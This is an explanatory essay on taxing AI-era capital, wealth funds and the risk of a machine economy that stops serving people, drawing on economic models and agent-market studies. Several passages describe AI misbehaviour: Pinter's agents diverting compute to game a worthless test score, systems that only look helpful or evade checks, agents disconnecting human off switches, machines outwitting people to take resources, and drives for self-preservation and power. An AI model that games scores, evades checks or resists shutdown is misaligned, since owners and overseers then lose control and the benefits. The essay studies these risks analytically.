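At first, the 8 percent tax raises four times as much as the 2 percent tax. After about 22 years, the 2 percent tax raises more each year because it lets the capital grow by 7.8 percent a year instead of 1.2 percent. (If the taxes were subtracted directly from the growth rate, leaving 8 and 2 percent, this would take about 24 years.) Its total revenue catches up after about 36 years. Someone who was 60 when the taxes began would probably have preferred the 8 percent tax, while their grandchildren would probably have preferred the 2 percent tax.

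The best rate therefore depends on how much people discount the future. Korinek and Lockwood multiply the value of consumption by a factor β for each year of waiting, so if β is 0.96, people value next year's consumption 4 percent less than this year's. They also assume that doubling someone's consumption is worth the same whether that person is rich or poor. The total value of a tax rate τ to people is then:

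ln(τ) / (1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τ) / (1 − β)² + a constant

The first term rises with the tax rate because people get a larger part of the capital each year. The second falls because the capital grows more slowly. The sum is highest when:

τ = 1 − β

If β is 0.96, the best rate is 4 percent. More patient people with a β of 0.98 would choose 2 percent, and less patient people with a β of 0.92 would choose 8 percent. The economy's growth rate affects only the constant, so it doesn't change the best rate.

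This last result depends on the assumption about doubling. If extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer, they have less reason to wait for a much richer future. In a variant where capital would grow by 20 percent a year without tax, Korinek and Lockwood find a best tax rate of about 11 percent. With the 10 percent growth in the table, the same formula gives 6.6 percent.

A government could take much more from resources that machines cannot reproduce. Once the mine in the steel example is full, a government could tax nearly all the surplus steel and the mine would still have all the robots it can use. Korinek and Lockwood make the same point about monopoly profits and other rents, meaning returns beyond what it takes to get an owner to invest. They say a government could tax rents at close to 100 percent if it could identify them, but it is hard to tell a rent from a reward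 for taking a risk.

### Is an AI firm consuming or investing?

A tax on consumption requires somebody to decide what counts as consumption. Suppose an AI firm buys $1 million of compute. Its agents use 60 percent of it for customers' bookkeeping and the rest for mathematical puzzles that they tend to pursue but no customer asked for. The firm could record the whole $1 million as a business cost.

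Tax inspectors have to separate business expenses from private consumption. With a company car, they can ask whether the owner drove it for work or to the beach, but an AI agent has no obvious private life to separate from its work. Its electricity could count as an input to production, like the workers' food in von Neumann's model. Even solving puzzles might be research that proves useful later.

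A government could avoid the question by taxing every sale, but the revenue would then depend on how many firms the production is split between. In the first example, the power company, AI firm and robot maker had combined sales of $290 to produce one $150 robot. A 10 percent tax on all sales would raise $29 from them, but only $15 if they merged into one company, so the tax would encourage such firms to merge.

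The harvesting tax doesn't depend on what machines are for, but it misses whatever the AI system has already spent on itself. A tax on all capital before that spending would reach more, although officials would have to value the capital. Korinek and Lockwood suggest corporate income tax could be a starting point, since it already applies to legal entities that are not people. But it would need large changes, because companies can deduct interest and the wear on their machines, which exempts much of the ordinary return on capital.

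### AI profits held abroad

A government also has to be able to tax the profits, which is harder when the AI company is foreign. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country like the United Kingdom that uses AI from abroad, in a stock-flow consistent simulation with 2,000 households. In the model, the AI company charges a licence fee well above its costs, and about 13 percent of the country's output goes abroad this way every year. Ordinary corporate tax misses almost all of this money because local firms deduct the fee as a business expense.

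Wossnig compares several taxes:

| Tax | Revenue, as a share of output | Foreign ownership of the country's capital in the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 69% |
| 15 percent on income from robots | 1.5% | 64% |
| 10 percent on AI revenue earned in the country | 3.7% | 51% |
| 30 percent on the fee as it leaves, paid out to residents | 4.0% | 40% |

A robot tax is easy to collect because the robots are physically in the country, but the robots earn only an ordinary return. Most of the lasting profit comes from the AI model, whose owner is abroad. A tax on wealth held in the country cannot capture that profit either.

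The ownership arithmetic also explains the last column. The foreign company uses its fees to buy shares in the country's firms, while residents spend much of their income. How much the company ends up owning depends on an assumption about trade. If it instead took all its fees home as goods, it would own none of the country's capital, but output would be about 30 percent lower because less of it would be invested locally.

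The tax on AI revenue raises the same amount if the company moves its data centres abroad, but less if the company books the fee in a tax haven. When Wossnig allows for this, revenue under a full set of taxes falls from about 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output. *Artificial Intelligence & the Global Minimum Tax* (2026) cites an estimate that tax havens already cost governments $500 billion to $600 billion a year in corporate tax. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) relays an argument that such losses are a reason to tax AI activity or rents instead of reported profit.

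The size of the fee in Wossnig's model is an assumption. Competition from free AI models could reduce it, which would also limit foreign ownership but leave the government with less to tax. It could also grow to a quarter or even half of output as AI does more of the work. If the AI company belongs to residents, as most would in the United States, the government can still tax the profits through ordinary taxes on wealth and dividends, and the problem becomes inequality at home.

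Bastani and colleagues also find that public finances depend on where the owners of capital live. If foreigners provide all the new capital, EU deficits grow even if public services don't. A country collects no consumption tax on profits paid to owners abroad, and no profit tax either if only the owner's home country taxes them.

### Public wealth funds

A government that owned shares in AI companies would receive dividends wherever the companies moved or booked their profits. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares several ways to share the income from machines. With a universal basic income, the government pays everyone cash. With a sovereign wealth fund, the government owns capital and can pay the returns to residents, as Alaska does, or use them to support public services, as Norway does. Under universal basic capital, each citizen owns shares directly, perhaps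 with limits on selling them. According to ZNetwork's *AI populism could redeem the AI transition*, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California officials in May 2026 to explore universal basic capital.

Korinek and Lockwood like public funds partly because they work as insurance. A fund that owns AI shares would earn little if AI disappointed, but a lot if AI replaced most workers and wage taxes brought in little revenue. But the government would have to buy the shares before they became too expensive.

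But a fund that pays out part of its wealth grows more slowly than the holdings of owners who don't. Suppose all the capital is worth 100 and earns 5 percent a year. A fund that owns half of it and pays out 4 percent of its holdings each year pays people 2 in the first year. A 2 percent tax on all capital raises the same amount. If the other owners reinvest everything, the fund pays out 3.3 a year after 50 years, while the tax raises 9.0.

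The results differ because the tax slows every owner's growth, so the government always gets 2 percent of the total. The fund's payments slow only its own growth, so its share falls from half to about an eighth. After 50 years the economy with the fund is larger, at about 690 compared with about 450, but most of the extra wealth belongs to the other owners. They would have good reason to prefer the fund and to lobby against the tax or try to leave.

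Combining ownership and taxation would make sense, with a fund investing part of the tax revenue. In Wossnig's model, governments that tax enough build up a fund from their surpluses, but a government that owns shares and relies on a 15 percent income tax to pay for a promised basic income runs up debts that grow without limit.

*An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) estimates how productive AI would have to be for its profits to pay for a basic income worth 11 percent of GDP. If the public gets 15 percent of the profits, AI would have to be five to six times as productive as existing automation. If the public gets a third, the required productivity falls by about half. Higher taxes or a larger public fund could therefore make a basic income possible much sooner.

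### Who would enforce the law?

All of these plans assume that governments still collect taxes and that courts still recognise people's shares. Trammell and Ho describe the worry that this will not last once people's work is worth little. Democracy and the welfare state grew after the Industrial Revolution, when factories needed healthy, educated workers, and those workers could strike. If robots did all the work, a government could stop paying a basic income without losing any production. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers it possible but unlikely that AGI would concentrate the world economy enough to make democratic institutions break down.

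Trammell and Ho think this may be too pessimistic. Rich countries already support the elderly, the disabled and the destitute, whose work earns little. Rich taxpayers also help to control each other, because their taxes fund the courts that punish anyone who cheats. This arrangement could continue indefinitely after AGI.

But today's pensioners are a weaker precedent than they seem. They vote, most of them have children who work, and nearly everyone who pays for pensions expects to collect one. The owners of a machine economy might have none of these reasons to support people without property. They would still need courts to settle their own disputes, but they could agree to enforce property law only among themselves and stop paying everyone else. Trammell and Ho concede that a shock or a new bargain among the wealthy could upset the arrangement.

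Shares offer some protection against a government that stops paying benefits, because the dividends don't depend on a yearly vote. Shareholders can also vote on what a company does. But shares are legal claims too, and the same government could cancel them or tax the dividends away. Tax law also requires an identifiable taxpayer, which is a problem if an AI system's owner can't be traced.

As an example of more direct control, Trammell and Ho imagine giving citizens machines that they could shut down with a switch. People could then stop production, much as workers do in a strike. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that such switches would be dangerous on a power grid or a water system. The switches would also protect people only if nobody could disconnect them, and the AI agents that maintained the machines might be able to do so.

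## Would competition favour machines that stop producing for people?

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes model an economy in which people own every firm and decide how much electricity each machine gets, so people have the off switches that Trammell and Ho imagine. In the model, competition can still lead to an economy that makes nothing for people, because software that copies itself more often spreads faster than software that serves customers.

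### Machines that copy their own software

In the model, machines and electricity produce output, which can be either consumer goods or new machines:

consumer goods + new machines = F(H, E)

H is the number of machines and E is the electricity they use. Doubling both doubles output. Machines last for one period, the electricity supply is fixed, and there are no workers.

Ely and Szentes don't choose a particular F. As an example, suppose it is 4 × H × E / (H + E), and there are 1,000 units of electricity:

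| Machines | Total output | Needed to replace the machines | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,333 | 500 | 833 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 2,667 | 2,000 | 667 |
| 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 |

People do best with 1,000 machines. Beyond that, an extra machine adds less output than it takes to replace it.

Each machine's software contains a number, h. The machine first makes h copies of itself, including the software, and then turns the rest of its output into consumer goods. People can't change the software, but a copying error occasionally changes h, much like a genetic mutation.

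A market equilibrium is a set of prices at which every firm maximises its profit, no firm can gain by entering or leaving, and supply equals demand. In the best equilibrium of the example, h is 1, and a machine, a consumer good and a unit of electricity can each cost $1. A firm runs one machine on one unit of electricity. It produces a new machine, which replaces the old one, and a consumer good, which it sells to pay for the electricity. People earn $1,000 by selling electricity and spend it on 1,000 consumer goods.

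An equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if mutant machines, when too few to affect prices, can't multiply faster than ordinary ones. Since ordinary machines exactly replace themselves, a mutant spreads if it leaves more than one copy per period.

### Two types of machine

Suppose a mutant has an h of 1.1, so that one unit of electricity gives 1.1 new machines and 0.9 consumer goods. If buyers can read the software, this type of machine can have its own price, p. A firm that buys one, runs it and sells everything it makes earns:

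0.9 + 1.1p − p − 1 = 0.1 × (p − 1)

If p is below $1, the firm loses money, so nobody wants these machines and their price can fall to zero. A firm that already owns one then does best to leave it unplugged, and the mutants die out.

But if buyers pay the full $1, the firm breaks even and the mutants multiply. Ely and Szentes prove that a stable equilibrium exists when software is transparent, but not every equilibrium is stable. Buyers also have to turn down machines whose only advantage is that they make more machines to sell.

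If buyers can't tell the two types apart, mutants fetch the same price and get the same electricity as ordinary machines. The number of mutants then grows by 10 percent a period, while the ordinary machines only replace themselves. Ely and Szentes examine only whether such an invasion can begin. The table below follows it further, assuming that 10 of the 1,000 machines are mutants at the start and that firms share the electricity equally among all machines.

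| Period | Ordinary machines | Mutants | Total output | Consumer goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 990 | 10 | 2,000 | 999 |
| 25 | 990 | 108 | 2,094 | 985 |
| 40 | 990 | 453 | 2,362 | 875 |
| 50 | 990 | 1,174 | 2,736 | 454 |
| 60 | 990 | 2,005 | 2,999 | 1 |

Consumers would hardly notice a change for the first 25 periods, but by period 60 they have lost nearly everything. By then GDP, which counts new machines as investment, has risen by half, as it might in a "Hollow Economy". Unlike the steel loop, this economy stops growing, because there is no more electricity.

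Ely and Szentes find that when firms cannot see a machine's software, the only stable equilibrium is one in which machines make nothing but machines. Electricity and machines are then worthless, and no firm can do better because none can tell which machines would make consumer goods.

### Nearly perfect inspection

Ely and Szentes also consider buyers who can roughly measure how many copies a machine makes. They find that the good equilibrium is still unstable, however small the measurement errors are.

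Suppose the errors are at most 0.1 in either direction and become steadily rarer as they approach that limit. An ordinary machine never gets a reading above 1.1, so buyers scrap all the copies from any machine that does.

| Copies per machine | Chance of detection | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 50% | 0.55 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.001 | 0.005% | 1.001 |

A mutant that makes a tenth as many extra copies is a hundred times less likely to be caught, so mutants that make only a few extra copies always escape.

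But the mutants spread slowly. In this example, even the fastest takes about 140 periods to double its numbers, and it would take nearly 14,000 if the errors were ten times smaller. Better inspection might not stop the mutants, but it could give people a very long time to respond.

The result also depends on the largest errors being extremely rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally common, buyers would catch the 1.01 mutant 5 percent of the time. Its growth factor would then be 0.96, so it would die out. Buyers could also compare machines with the same ancestry, since the average of a thousand readings could reveal an excess of 0.01 copies that one reading can't.

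The assumption that people can't change the software matters even more. When machines make only machines, electricity is free, so anyone who could program a machine to make consumer goods would earn a fortune. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make a related objection in *The Selfish Machine*. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and power, but Boudry and Friederich reply that evolution is less Darwinian when people direct it, as animal breeders do. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry still sees a grave danger if AI systems escape human supervision.

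### An economy of, by and for machines

Machines own nothing in Ely and Szentes's model. Six years earlier, Anton Korinek had considered what might happen if they did. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, a set of conference slides, treats people and machines in the same way. Both use resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply work. In a simple version:

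output = land^α × (A × people + B × machines)^(1 − α)

A is the amount of work a person can do, and B is the amount a machine can do. Land stands for anything in fixed supply, including energy. Following Thomas Malthus, Korinek assumes that the populations of people and machines both grow until they have just enough to sustain their numbers.

For example, suppose there are 100 units of land, α is 0.5, and a machine does four times as much work as a person. Each person and each machine needs one unit of output per period.

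| | People | Machines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| People own the land | 133 | 67 | 200 |
| Machines own the land | 0 | 400 | 400 |

When people own the land, machines allow the economy to support more people. A person's wage is 0.25, a quarter of what they need, and land rent provides the rest. The machines earn just enough to maintain themselves, so even if they were legally free, they would be what Korinek calls "emancipated but broke".

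When machines own the land, they use the rent to support more machines. A person could earn only 0.125 by working, so no people survive, even though output is at its highest. Korinek therefore calls it a fallacy that an economy needs people to provide demand.

If machines keep improving, people's wages and numbers fall towards zero in the model unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- Machines have no property rights, so people keep all the rent.
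- Machines have no use for the scarce resources that people's consumer goods require.
- Machines need something that only people can help to make.

The Malthusian assumption may make the outlook for people seem too bleak. People in rich countries have long had fewer children than their incomes could support. If the population stayed at 100 and people owned the land, each person would have 1.25 units of output instead of 1.

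Korinek's slides for a later conference, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), explain how machines might obtain resources legally, by being more productive or more patient than people, or illegally, by outwitting people or using force. Computer viruses already take resources without owning anything. Korinek's possible remedies include a guaranteed subsistence income and a "human reservation", which would give people restricted rights to scarce resources, such as land they could use but not sell.

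In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, Korinek (2019) sees early signs of such an economy. He counts investment as spending on machines, and investment made up 18 percent of US GDP in 2018, compared with 68 percent for household consumption. The true figure would be higher, because firms record most of what AI uses as intermediate purchases. But investment also includes machines that make things for people, such as a bakery's new oven, so these figures can't show whether machines are producing for people or for other machines.

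In a more recent lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek repeats that an economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines" is possible, and adds that it isn't what people want.

### Changing the parameters but not the structure

In February 2026, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit argued that most economists who write about AGI mistakenly keep the structure of today's economy, with people as the only consumers, and change only parameters, such as by assuming faster growth or a lower labour share. Kulveit named Korinek as the main exception.

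Kulveit questions several assumptions that economists often leave unstated:

| Usual assumption | How AGI could break it |
|---|---|
| Only people consume | AI systems with capital and goals of their own could spend on those goals |
| People's wants are fairly stable and their own | AI could shape them, as parents shape a five-year-old's |
| The law protects property | Protection depends on a state with the power and will to provide it |
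| Firms and traders are separate and countable | AI systems can copy themselves, split and merge |
| Firms stay small enough to need markets | AI could make both trade and central management much cheaper |
| People can own capital but not labour | AI is property like a machine, but it acts and learns like a worker |

Kulveit calculates that if an analysis depends on ten such assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being right, all ten hold only 0.6 percent of the time. But this treats the assumptions as independent. One commenter thought most of Kulveit's objections to a particular essay came down to two worries: that AI might not do what people want, and that law, markets or democracy might fail. With only two independent assumptions, each 60 percent likely, both would hold 36 percent of the time.

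Kulveit replied with the example of a philanthropist who sets up a foundation to advance science and puts AI systems in charge. The foundation keeps the rights to its discoveries and reinvests all its income. The AI systems do exactly what the founder asked and no law has failed, yet people receive none of the income and have no say in how the foundation spends it.

The criticism is fair when applied to models that assume secure ownership and conclude that people can live off their shares. But a model can keep some familiar assumptions and still reach a worrying result. Ely and Szentes's model has human owners, human consumers and enforceable property rights, and people still end up with nothing.

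### Could owners choose what their machines are for?

One reply is that machines do what their owners pay for. An owner who wants yachts has little reason to buy a robot that only builds robots. Korinek's model supports this reply as long as people keep the land, because they then gain from better machines. Ely and Szentes's model supports it only if buyers can see what the software does. Hadfield and Koh give a reason to doubt that buyers can, because even developers can't be sure what the AI agents they train are optimising.

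Prices may push AI agents back towards useful work even when nobody can control them directly. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models agents that care about their firm's profit but also about a score that is worthless to the owner, such as one for passing a test without solving the real problem. If agents everywhere divert compute to their scores, firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Useful AI work then becomes more profitable at the margin, which gives the agents a reason to return to it. In an economy without workers, wages could not have this effect, although changes in the prices of goods could still help.

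Diversion also makes a shared disaster more likely in Pinter's model, and a disaster reduces profits but not scores. Suppose a disaster would destroy half of output. If its probability rises from 10 to 60 percent, the share of profit a firm can expect to keep falls from 95 to 70 percent, so useful work becomes less attractive and agents divert even more. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values, and their central guesses implied the low level, at least for now.

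Owners can pay to check their agents, but this doesn't always help. If all firms check more, wages rise, and useful AI work becomes less profitable. Pinter finds that moving some money from buying AI capacity to checking the agents works better.

Even owners whose machines obey them could fall behind if they own the wrong machines. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares them to the aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, who kept their land while most of the growth went to new railways and factories. A commenter on Kulveit's essay answered that AI agents could find the new investments for human owners. The agents would have to hand over the profits, but they would not need to share human values more broadly.

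### Could the law stop firms from owning themselves?

A government could require every firm to have human owners who are entitled to its profits. The strongest support for this is Korinek's model, in which people survive if machines can't own land. The rule would need to cover cases like Kulveit's foundation, which has a human founder but pays no one. Courts would also have to stop AI systems from taking resources illegally.

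In Ely and Szentes's model, such a law would change nothing because people already own everything. A law that made software easier to inspect would do more, but under the model's assumptions even very good inspection only slows the mutants' spread.

### Would machines without owners run out of capital?

Investors might refuse to fund machines that do nothing for them. In Ely and Szentes's model, this safeguard works only when software is transparent, because otherwise investors can't tell which machines to refuse.

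*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that natural selection can favour helpful AI if people support the helpful systems. AI systems that share software or data centres may all fail together. If people restore the helpful ones first, those systems are more likely to survive the failure.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system's copies double in a normal period if they help people and triple if they don't. Every fourth period, a failure stops all growth, and only the copies that people restore survive. The table shows how much the system multiplies over four periods.

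| Copies that help people | People restore only helpful copies | People restore half of all copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.5 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 5.7 |
| All | 8 | 4 |

A system in which three-quarters of the copies are helpful does best if people can tell the copies apart, but a system with no helpful copies does best if they can't. A system with no helpful copies would also do best if AI systems could restore themselves, because they would then multiply 27-fold without help from people.

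Helpful behaviour therefore depends on AI systems needing people and on people being able to judge them. Lo and Zhao find that both conditions can weaken over time. AI systems may learn to repair themselves, and people may stop checking because checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Penalties can help, but very strong penalties combined with unreliable checks may favour systems that only look helpful or evade the checks. If people later lift the restrictions and stop rewarding helpful systems, helpful behaviour gradually disappears.

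## How close are today's AI firms and AI agents to trading only with each other?

AI systems still depend on people for repairs, electricity and money, but AI firms already do a lot of business with each other and invest in each other. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), counts 972 such investments between 2021 and 2025 among 1,246 firms, from makers of computing equipment to sellers of AI applications.

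By value, 28.7 percent of AI firms' investment deals were in other AI firms, and 55.2 percent of the investment that AI firms received came from other AI firms. Both figures are based on the same deals between AI firms, but they differ because the deals in which AI firms invested were worth nearly twice as much in total as the deals in which they received money.

Frost and colleagues call an investment circular if one of the two firms also supplied the other at any point in those five years. Circular deals made up 16.1 percent of the deals between AI firms but 46.4 percent of their value, so they were much larger on average than the others. Since 55.2 percent of the investment AI firms received came from other AI firms, circular deals seem to account for about a quarter of all the investment they received (46.4 percent of 55.2 percent).

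That estimate is probably too high, because the study counts the full value of a deal even if only one investor trades with the company it funds. If ten investors each put $1 billion into an AI lab and one of them sells it chips, the whole $10 billion counts as circular.

In 64 percent of the circular relationships, a firm invests in its customer. Quartz (2026) describes deals in which chipmakers and large cloud companies take stakes in AI labs, which then commit to buying chips or computing from them for years. In the other 36 percent, a customer invests in its supplier, or the two firms supply each other.

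Such deals can make business sense. A supplier sees how much its customer uses and how fast the customer is growing, so it may be able to judge better than a bank whether the customer is a good investment.

### Why the loop is not closed

Suppose a chipmaker pays $100 for new shares in an AI lab, and the lab spends the $100 on chips that cost $40 to make. The chipmaker gets its $100 back, records a profit of $60 and owns part of the lab. GDP includes the chips as investment but excludes the shares.

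The two firms could repeat this every year without any other customers. But each time, the chipmaker would use up $40 of materials and labor and get only shares in return. Those shares are worth something only if the lab eventually sells to somebody else.

The steel company and the robot maker did not have this problem, because each received goods it needed for its own production. A chipmaker and a lab could form a similar loop if the lab's AI designed chips and ran factories well enough to replace everything the chipmaker used up. Pairs of AI firms that supply each other come closest, but they make up at most 36 percent of the circular relationships, and they still need people.

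AI firms pay people to write software, build data centres and keep the power on. People also own the firms, directly or through pension and investment funds, and they provide much of the new money. Sources outside the AI sector provided 44.8 percent of investment. Eren (2026) finds in *Building AI on credit* that long-term debt and complex arrangements that keep borrowing off firms' balance sheets are paying for a rising share of AI infrastructure.

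Lenders want their money back with interest, so AI firms will need paying customers. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) concludes that the boom can last only if AI firms meet high earnings expectations. Many of the customers will be other businesses, but most of those businesses sell to people, or to firms that do.

In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) warned that an AI bust could disrupt credit markets as much as the 2008 financial crisis did, according to The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026). One concern was that firms in circular deals might pledge the same asset to several lenders. Today's AI firms could also go bankrupt for lack of human customers, which could not cause a financial crisis in a closed machine economy, though other things could.

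### Agents that have to earn their energy

AI firms trade because people set them up to make money. *AI Agent Economics* (Zhang and Shang, 2026) tests whether AI agents would develop an economy of their own if nobody told them how to behave towards each other.

The main experiment has 12 simulated worlds, each with six agents. OpenAI's GPT models run the agents in half of the worlds, and DeepSeek's models run them in the other half. Each agent starts with 38 units of energy. It uses 3 units a day to stay in the world and 0.08 units each time it calls its AI model, and it drops out for good if its energy reaches zero.

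Agents can create new energy only by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Each world offers three puzzles a day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units of energy. The agents can send messages, elect a leader and give each other energy. In half of the worlds the leader decides who gets the puzzles, and in the rest the software assigns them at random. The agents have instructions to survive, but none to trade, cooperate or keep promises.

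Across 12 worlds, each lasting up to 25 days, the agents made 86 transfers worth about 135 units in total. Two of the worlds had no transfers. The agents also made 18 loans. In the worlds where leaders assigned puzzles, agents exchanged a vote for a puzzle three times. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for support, won the election, but gave the puzzles to three other agents and later admitted breaking its promise.

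Much of this was closer to emergency aid than to trade. In 34 cases, the agent receiving energy would not have had enough for the next day's charge without the transfer, and in 30 of those cases it was still in the world after the charge. Energy was the only good in the agents' economy, so they had little else to exchange besides votes and access to puzzles.

These economies were also far from self-sustaining. The agents solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units, but they used about four times as much, roughly 3,800 units, on daily charges and model calls. They ran mostly on the energy they started with and lasted 11 days on average.

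Even the 944 units came from outside. The experimenters were in effect the customers, because their software created energy whenever an agent solved a puzzle, although no agent had any use for the solution.

Zhang and Shang also varied the rules. In one world without puzzles, the agents sent 83 messages and held elections but transferred no energy. In four other worlds, where running out of energy had no consequences, the agents made only 1 transfer, compared with 41 in four matching worlds. The two worlds with GPT agents accounted for 39 of the 40 fewer transfers. The DeepSeek agents had made hardly any transfers even in the matching worlds.

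Agents helped each other about as often when the instruction to survive was removed, which suggests they responded more to what energy did for them than to the wording of their instructions. But they had learned from human writing, which is full of loans, elections and broken promises, so they didn't have to invent these from nothing.

### Five models without trade

*Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents* (Qian and Liu, 2025) simulates five economies over 20 years, using figures from China. The human workforce and the total capital stock stay fixed, while the number of AI agents grows steadily.

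| Model | Who produces | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People alone | Output stays at $9.0 trillion |
| 2 | People with help from AI | Output ends up 23.4% higher than in model 1 |
| 3 | As in model 2, with a bonus for connections between agents | 0.15% more than model 2 in the first year and 0.40% more in the last |
| 4 | People and AI separately | Higher output and faster growth than in model 2 |
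| 5 | As in model 4, with the bonus for connections | A growing lead over model 4 |

No agent buys or sells anything in these models, and everything produced counts as output whether or not anyone wants it. The models therefore can't show whether AI agents could be each other's customers.

Some of the results follow directly from the assumptions. In models 3 and 5, the bonus multiplies output by:

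1 + η × (number of agents / number of people)²

Because η is positive, connections between agents always raise output, but Qian and Liu's value of 0.07 for η makes the increase tiny. Their stated figures imply an increase of about 0.3 percent in the first year and 0.7 percent in the last, somewhat more than they report. They nevertheless describe it as "far exceeding the simple sum of individual contributions".

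The large gain in model 4 also comes from an assumption about how productive AI is. The model takes China's output in 2019, subtracts the amount its formula attributes to people, and attributes the rest to AI. AI agents are therefore credited with roughly two-fifths of that output, three years before ChatGPT came out. An economy in which agents this productive work independently is bound to do well.

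The gain in model 2 depends on how large a boost from AI the model assumes. Giving AI 15 percent of the capital reduces what people produce by about 6.5 percent. The assumed boost is large enough to easily make up for that loss, with a strength of 0.55 based on an experiment with an AI coding assistant. With a strength below about 0.12, the same formula gives lower output than if people had kept all the capital. The best division of capital, 76 percent for people and 24 percent for AI, also depends on these numbers.

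### AI agents as buyers and sellers

In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) repeated classic market experiments with language models in place of people. The models traded in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both make offers. Prices approached the level that balances supply and demand more slowly than with people, or never did, so the models missed more chances to trade profitably.

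Agents can also choose badly among sellers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, AI models differed in how well they handled messy search results and resisted manipulation. The differences grew as the market became more complex. An economy run by such agents could waste resources even if every payment went through.

In experiments like these, the researchers decide what the agents want. In *Artificial Institutions* (2026), for example, each market has four buyers and four sellers. Each buyer is given a value for the good and earns that value minus the price it pays. Such a test can measure how well agents trade, but not whether they would want anything from each other outside the laboratory.

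When agents trade real goods, they act on what people want. In *Project Deal*, the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models buy and sell employees' belongings for a week in December 2025. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace*, 69 employees took part, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then haggled in the messaging app Slack.

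The agents agreed on 186 deals, for goods including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls. They negotiated both sides of every sale, but people owned the goods, supplied the money and brought the goods in to exchange them. Hadfield and Koh call such agents proxy consumers.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude ran a small office shop whose customers were people. It managed the stock and set the prices, but it couldn't fill the fridge, so it had to email people at another company, Andon Labs, and ask them to restock it.

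### What do agents pay for?

Agents also make payments outside experiments, many of them through x402, a payment system for AI agents. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports figures from the analytics company Chainalysis showing that the blockchain Base had handled about 1,500 x402 payments by mid-2025 and more than 138 million a little over a year later. Agents use the system to buy current data, computing power, answers from more capable AI models and security checks on software. More than 87 percent of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

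The number of payments is a poor measure of real demand, because anyone can pay themselves. The companies that process x402 payments also cover the transaction fees, so paying yourself costs almost nothing. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, examined 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, made on Base over 280 days. They estimate that the fees totaled only about $356,000.

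To separate real purchases from other payments, the study checked whether the money ever left the payer's own group of linked wallets. It did in only 15 percent of payments. In 21.2 percent, the payer paid itself or the money went round a closed loop. The other 63.8 percent stayed between linked wallets, which might belong to one owner or be part of a payment company's internal bookkeeping.

The closed loops and self-payments made up more than half of the total value, leaving at most $20.3 million in independent purchases. Ling and colleagues could trace only $188,000 of that to a service they could identify. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* counts $15 million on several blockchains up to April 2026, after removing test payments and self-dealing, which is within this range.

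Not all of these buyers are AI agents, since an ordinary program that pays for data every hour leaves the same record. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, looked for signs of an agent, such as payments of varying amounts. Between 0.6 and 7.5 percent of the $25.6 million in likely purchases since May 2025 appeared to come from agents, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. Hodge puts the agents' spending at about $5,000 to $11,000 a month, while the employees in Project Deal had $6,900 to spend in one week.

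Hodge's method may miss agents that always buy the same service at the same price. Blockchain data also leave out agents that book flights or shop for people, because these agents usually pay by card. They may spend much more, but they are proxy consumers, like the agents in Project Deal.

The x402 agents rely on people for money too. Developers fund the agents' wallets, and around 90 percent of the active wallets that Chainalysis tracked received another deposit within 30 days, up from about 71 percent a year earlier. Grigera Naón takes this as a sign that developers now use agents for ongoing work, but an agent that covered its spending from its own earnings would not need the deposits.

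### How could anyone tell if the loop was closing?

Existing statistics mostly cover what machines can do. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) examine AI investment, the number of firms using AI, industrial robots, data centres' electricity use and job forecasts. They note that there are not yet worldwide data on automated payments or the tasks firms delegate to AI. The indicators they use could all rise in an economy that served people well, so a rise would not show that AI firms and agents were moving towards trading only with each other.

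A more direct measure would be the share of AI firms' sales that never leads to a human purchase. Suppose $80 of every $100 in sales goes into things that people or governments buy within the year, $15 into machines for ordinary industries, and $5 into machines for a group of firms that sell only to each other.

If every dollar of machines for ordinary industries later leads to a dollar of sales, divided in the same way, the amount that eventually reaches people is:

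80 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.15² × 80 + … = 80 / 0.85 = 94.1

The other $5.90 never reaches people. Without the group of firms that sell only to each other, the whole $100 would eventually reach people, even if AI firms sold mostly machines. If 90 percent of sales were machines for ordinary industries, the money would take ten rounds of sales on average to reach people. So a high share of investment alone doesn't show that the loop is closing. There would also have to be firms whose products lead only to more products for each other.

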